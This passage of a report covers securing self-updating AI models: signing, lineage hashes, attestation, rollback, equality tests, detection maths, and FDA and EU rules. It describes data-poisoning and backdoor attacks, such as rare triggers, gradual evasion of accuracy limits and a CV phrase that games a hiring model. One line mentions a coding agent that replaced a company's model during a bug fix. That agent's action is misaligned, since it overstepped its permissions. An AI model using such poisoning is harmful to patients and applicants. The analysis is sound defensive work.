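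Signing protects a model on its way from the operator to the user. A thief who has stolen the password to a company's model store, but not its signing key, can upload a poisoned model but can't sign it. Old signatures stay valid, though, so an attacker might reinstall an earlier version with a known fault. To prevent that, a device can refuse any version older than the one it has, unless the operator authorises a rollback.

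Signing a model doesn't protect against poisoned training data. If hostile accounts had used their feedback to change how Cursor's coding model behaved, the new version would still have come from Cursor's servers and passed Cursor's tests. The company would have signed it as usual, and customers who checked the signature would have installed it with confidence.

A phone that trains its own adapter would have to sign the result itself. The signature could show that nobody had replaced the adapter since training, but the phone would sign whatever the training program produced.

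### Recording lineage

A lineage makes it possible to ask where a change came from. For each update, the operator can record the hash of the training data, the hash of the training program with its settings, and the hash of the resulting weights. If H is the hash function, each entry e can also include the entry before it:

eₜ = H(eₜ₋₁, data hash, program hash, weights hash)

Anyone who alters an old entry also changes all the later ones, so if someone else holds a copy of the latest entry, an auditor will notice the alteration.

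Zhang and colleagues recommend that operators also record who submitted each update, check the training settings against an approved policy, and look for unusually large or concentrated changes in the weights. Checking the weights would catch crude attacks but not the spammer's report, which moves the filter's weights by a total distance of 0.52, the same distance as an honest report.

An auditor with the stored data can repeat an update and check whether it produces the same weights. The weights may differ slightly even without tampering, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Even a slight difference changes the hash, so the auditor has to compare the weights directly and decide how large a difference to accept. A successful repeat shows that the recorded data produced the model, but not whether any of that data was malicious.

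Lineage records are most useful once someone has found a fault. They can show which accounts supplied the data behind the fault and which other versions of the model learned from the same data. Such records are hard to keep with secure aggregation or on-device fine-tuning, because both withhold that information from the operator. A phone could keep its own record, but the operator would then have to trust a device that an attacker may control.

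### Attesting the update program

Attestation lets a device prove which program it is running. A protected part of the processor hashes the update program as it loads. It then signs the hash, along with a random number the operator has just sent, using a key that other software on the device can't read. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old reply. The operator compares the hash with that of the genuine program.

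In federated learning, this would make it harder for an attacker to switch off clipping on a phone, because they would also have to break the protected hardware. Researchers have broken such hardware on some devices, but doing so on thousands of phones is much harder.

Attestation covers the program but not its inputs. In the face-recognition attack, the attacker stands in front of the phone, which passes the check because it runs genuine software on a real picture from its own camera. A genuine keyboard also passes when someone types the same odd phrase into it all day.

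### Keeping clean versions

To roll back, an operator needs old versions and a way to find the last clean one. Storage is rarely the problem for adapters. Apple's former developer adapters were 160 MB each, and saving five versions of that size a day for 90 days would take 72 GB.

An operator who knows a prompt that reveals the fault can use binary search to find when it began, provided the fault has persisted since then. The operator tests the middle version, discards the half that can't contain the first faulty version, and repeats. Nine tests are enough for 450 versions.

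A model may have been poisoned before the first version that misbehaves, as in the sudden-collapse attack on image classifiers. With lineage records, the operator can go back to a version from before the suspicious accounts supplied any data. But if the release itself contained a dormant behaviour, no saved version is clean, and the operator needs a different starting model.

### Comparing answers from outside

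A customer who uses a model over the internet usually can't hash its weights, but can compare its answers with those of a reference copy. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, in which the tester collects prompts and answers from both models and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. The paper applies such tests to commercial services that run language models, and its dataset contains a million answers from five models.

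The tests use a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two answers are. In the simplest version, two identical answers score 1 and any others score 0. The tester calculates

D = (average similarity within the reference's answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

Suppose the reference model answers a question with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the service answers "yes" 80% of the time. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.82, two from the service with probability 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.74. D is 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02, whereas it would be 0 if the models were the same.

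In a finite sample, D varies by chance. To measure this variation, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random many times and calculate D for each split. If the real D is larger than almost all of these values, the models probably differ.

Such a test suits a service that claims to run a fixed release. On a model that is supposed to learn, it will eventually detect expected differences. An operator could avoid this problem by publishing a reference copy of each signed version. Customers could then check that the service was running the version it claimed to run, although that version might itself have been trained on poisoned data.

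An equality test also can't detect a difference on prompts the tester doesn't send. If an attacker has changed the answers to one prompt in 10,000, 1,000 random test prompts will probably include none of the affected ones.

### How many prompts a retest needs

If a planted behaviour appears on a share p of prompts, the chance that at least one of n random prompts reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 3/p prompts.

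| How often the behaviour appears | Chance of finding it with 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 100 | almost 100% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000,000 |

These figures assume the tester recognises the behaviour on sight. A real test would probably use another model as a judge. If the judge wrongly flags one normal answer in 1,000, a test with 30,000 prompts will produce about 30 false alarms and three real cases, and someone has to tell them apart.

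Frequent updates multiply the testing required. Cursor's five-hour update cycle allows almost five versions of its coding agent a day. Testing five versions a day for a behaviour that appears on one prompt in 10,000, using 30,000 prompts per version, takes 150,000 prompts a day, or about 55 million a year.

An operator who can run only 1,000 test prompts per version should use new ones each time. If the planted behaviour survives later updates, the chance of having detected it rises with each version and reaches 95% after 30 versions, or six days. By then, a service with ten million requests a day would have given about 6,000 bad answers. If the operator repeats the same 1,000 prompts, the chance of detection stays close to 9.5% however many versions it tests.

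If a million phones each train their own adapter, testing every adapter with 30,000 prompts would take 30 billion prompts, and the operator would have to start again after the next round of updates. Even at one second per answer, each phone would be busy for more than eight hours, far longer than it took to train an adapter in the smartphone experiment.

The operator could instead test each phone with fewer prompts. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 100 of the million phones. If every phone answers 300 random prompts, the operator has a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, using a hundredth of the prompts. This would reveal that an attack had taken place, but on average the operator would identify only three of the poisoned phones and clear the other 97. An attack on a single person's phone would almost certainly go unnoticed.

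A tester is much more likely to find planted behaviour with a hint about which subjects to test. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 concerns a certain product, and the planted behaviour appears on half of those prompts and nowhere else. It still appears on only one prompt in 10,000 overall, but five questions about the product have a 97% chance of revealing it. Lineage can provide the hint by showing which subjects the latest training data covered, so that the operator can concentrate the test on those. This doesn't work if the trigger is a secret phrase, because neither random prompts nor ordinary questions about the subject would contain it.

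### US change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can choose instead to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without asking again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

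A plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. An FDA webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), described an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make the system faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new submission, but using the system with a different dose of its imaging drug requires one because the plan does not mention that change.

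A covert attack could stay within such a plan. Suppose the minimum sensitivity is 90% and the system currently finds 94% of cancers. An attacker then poisons the retraining data so that the system ignores any lesion in an image with a certain faint artefact. If the artefact occurs in 1% of the images that show cancer, sensitivity falls to 93.1%. The new version still meets the requirement, although it misses every cancer in images with the artefact.

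Some FDA recommendations would make covert attacks harder. In the 2024 version of its guidance, which the 2025 version replaced, the FDA recommended test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. Kaspersky's test of its spam filter lacked this separation. The manufacturer should also compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If each version could be half a percentage point worse than the one before, a gradual attack could lower sensitivity from 94% to 90% over eight updates without any single drop looking serious, but a comparison with the original would show the whole decline.

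The 2024 version also addresses poisoning directly. One example question in an appendix is what controls prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting data to affect the model's performance. The document is non-binding, and the FDA notes that not all of its dozens of example questions apply to every device.

Automatic updates are harder to regulate because no one reviews the new version before patients depend on it. The FDA is willing to consider plans for self-updating devices and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for the changes. A program can easily enforce a minimum accuracy or a maximum change in the weights, but an update that adds a backdoor with a rare trigger may satisfy both, as well as the certified limits described earlier.

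The FDA had not settled what such guardrails should look like for generative AI. In *FDA Perspective*, a set of slides on mental-health devices, Guerrieri (2025) asks how specific a plan can be for this technology and what boundaries automatic updates need. Guerrieri also warns that changes in the performance of AI devices can be hard to identify.

### EU rules for systems that keep learning

The strictest requirements of the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or control safety functions in certain products. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must first complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

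*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains how Article 3 defines a substantial modification. It is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must have assessed these changes at the time of the conformity assessment.

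Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. It also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, where appropriate through measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. Unlike the FDA's appendix, these rules are binding law, but they set no minimum level of poisoning that a system must withstand.

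None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment doesn't change the wording of Article 15, but it adds that a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements also counts, under certain conditions, as meeting those in Article 15.

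Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. It isn't clear how this applies to systems that keep learning. A provider could argue that a system which updates its weights every night still has its original design, because that design includes the nightly updates.

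CERRE's example of a hiring system shows how a covert change might pass. A company retrains the system on the last twelve months of job applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. CERRE treats this as a borderline case that depends on what the first assessment covered. Suppose a recruitment agency puts the same unusual phrase into the CVs of its best candidates. The company hires many of them, and the system learns that the phrase predicts success. The agency can then add it to the CVs of weak candidates. All the training data are genuine, and overall accuracy could easily stay within the limits the provider declared.

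This change would probably fall outside the exception in Article 43, because the provider never planned for it and it makes the system less robust. But nobody would order a new assessment without knowing about the phrase. The provider must monitor the system after sale, and that monitoring might eventually reveal that the agency's candidates do unusually well. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan it.

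The exception also gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly, which saves work but leaves more room for a covert change. CERRE points out that the scope of the first assessment is a strategic choice, since it affects who will have to reassess the system later.

Monitoring one system may not be enough if others depend on it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and a second, from a different company, to raise an alarm if a patient gets worse afterwards. The second system uses the first one's estimate to set its alarm threshold. A routine update to the first system, fully covered by its plan, could therefore make the second less reliable without any change to the second. An attacker who slightly lowered some risk estimates could delay alarms, and each company's own tests might still look normal.

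A draft guideline for the Cyber Resilience Act offers a more useful criterion for security. According to CERRE, the criterion is whether a software update introduces new routes of attack or makes new kinds of attack possible. By that standard, turning on learning from users in a product whose model was previously fixed would deserve a new review even if accuracy stayed the same.

### Responsibility for a change made on a user's device

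A plan under the FDA's system should state whether every device will receive the same change or devices will adapt to a particular hospital or patient. The FDA expects the manufacturer to keep monitoring safety and performance in either case. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell. The manufacturer thus remains responsible for a device that retrains itself in a hospital. But the manufacturer could follow the plan exactly and still have a poisoned device in use, and if the training data never leave the hospital, it may have no practical way to find out.

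In the EU, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system replaces the original provider as the provider of that particular system. This makes sense if a hospital adds a new function. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help the new one, for example by handing over technical documentation and information on known faults, unless it had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

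The rule is poorly suited to devices that update their own models. If the update works as the original provider designed it, that provider presumably remains responsible, because nobody else chose to change the model. If an attacker poisoned the update, a very literal reading would make the attacker the new provider and release the original provider from responsibility. A court would be unlikely to accept this reading, but the article was clearly not written with such attacks in mind.

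CERRE sees a similar problem with AI agents, whose purpose may emerge from their actions rather than from anyone's decision to use them in a high-risk area. A coding agent that replaces a company's model while fixing a bug, as in Irregular's experiment, would raise the same question of who is responsible. The best argument for holding the company responsible is probably that it gave the agent the necessary permissions.

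Most of the systems in the earlier sections would not normally come under either set of rules. Spam filters, phone keyboards and general coding assistants are not medical devices, and ordinary uses of them are not on the EU's high-risk list. The list also excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so a phone that unlocks by face recognition needs no conformity assessment under the high-risk rules, even after it has learned to accept a second face.
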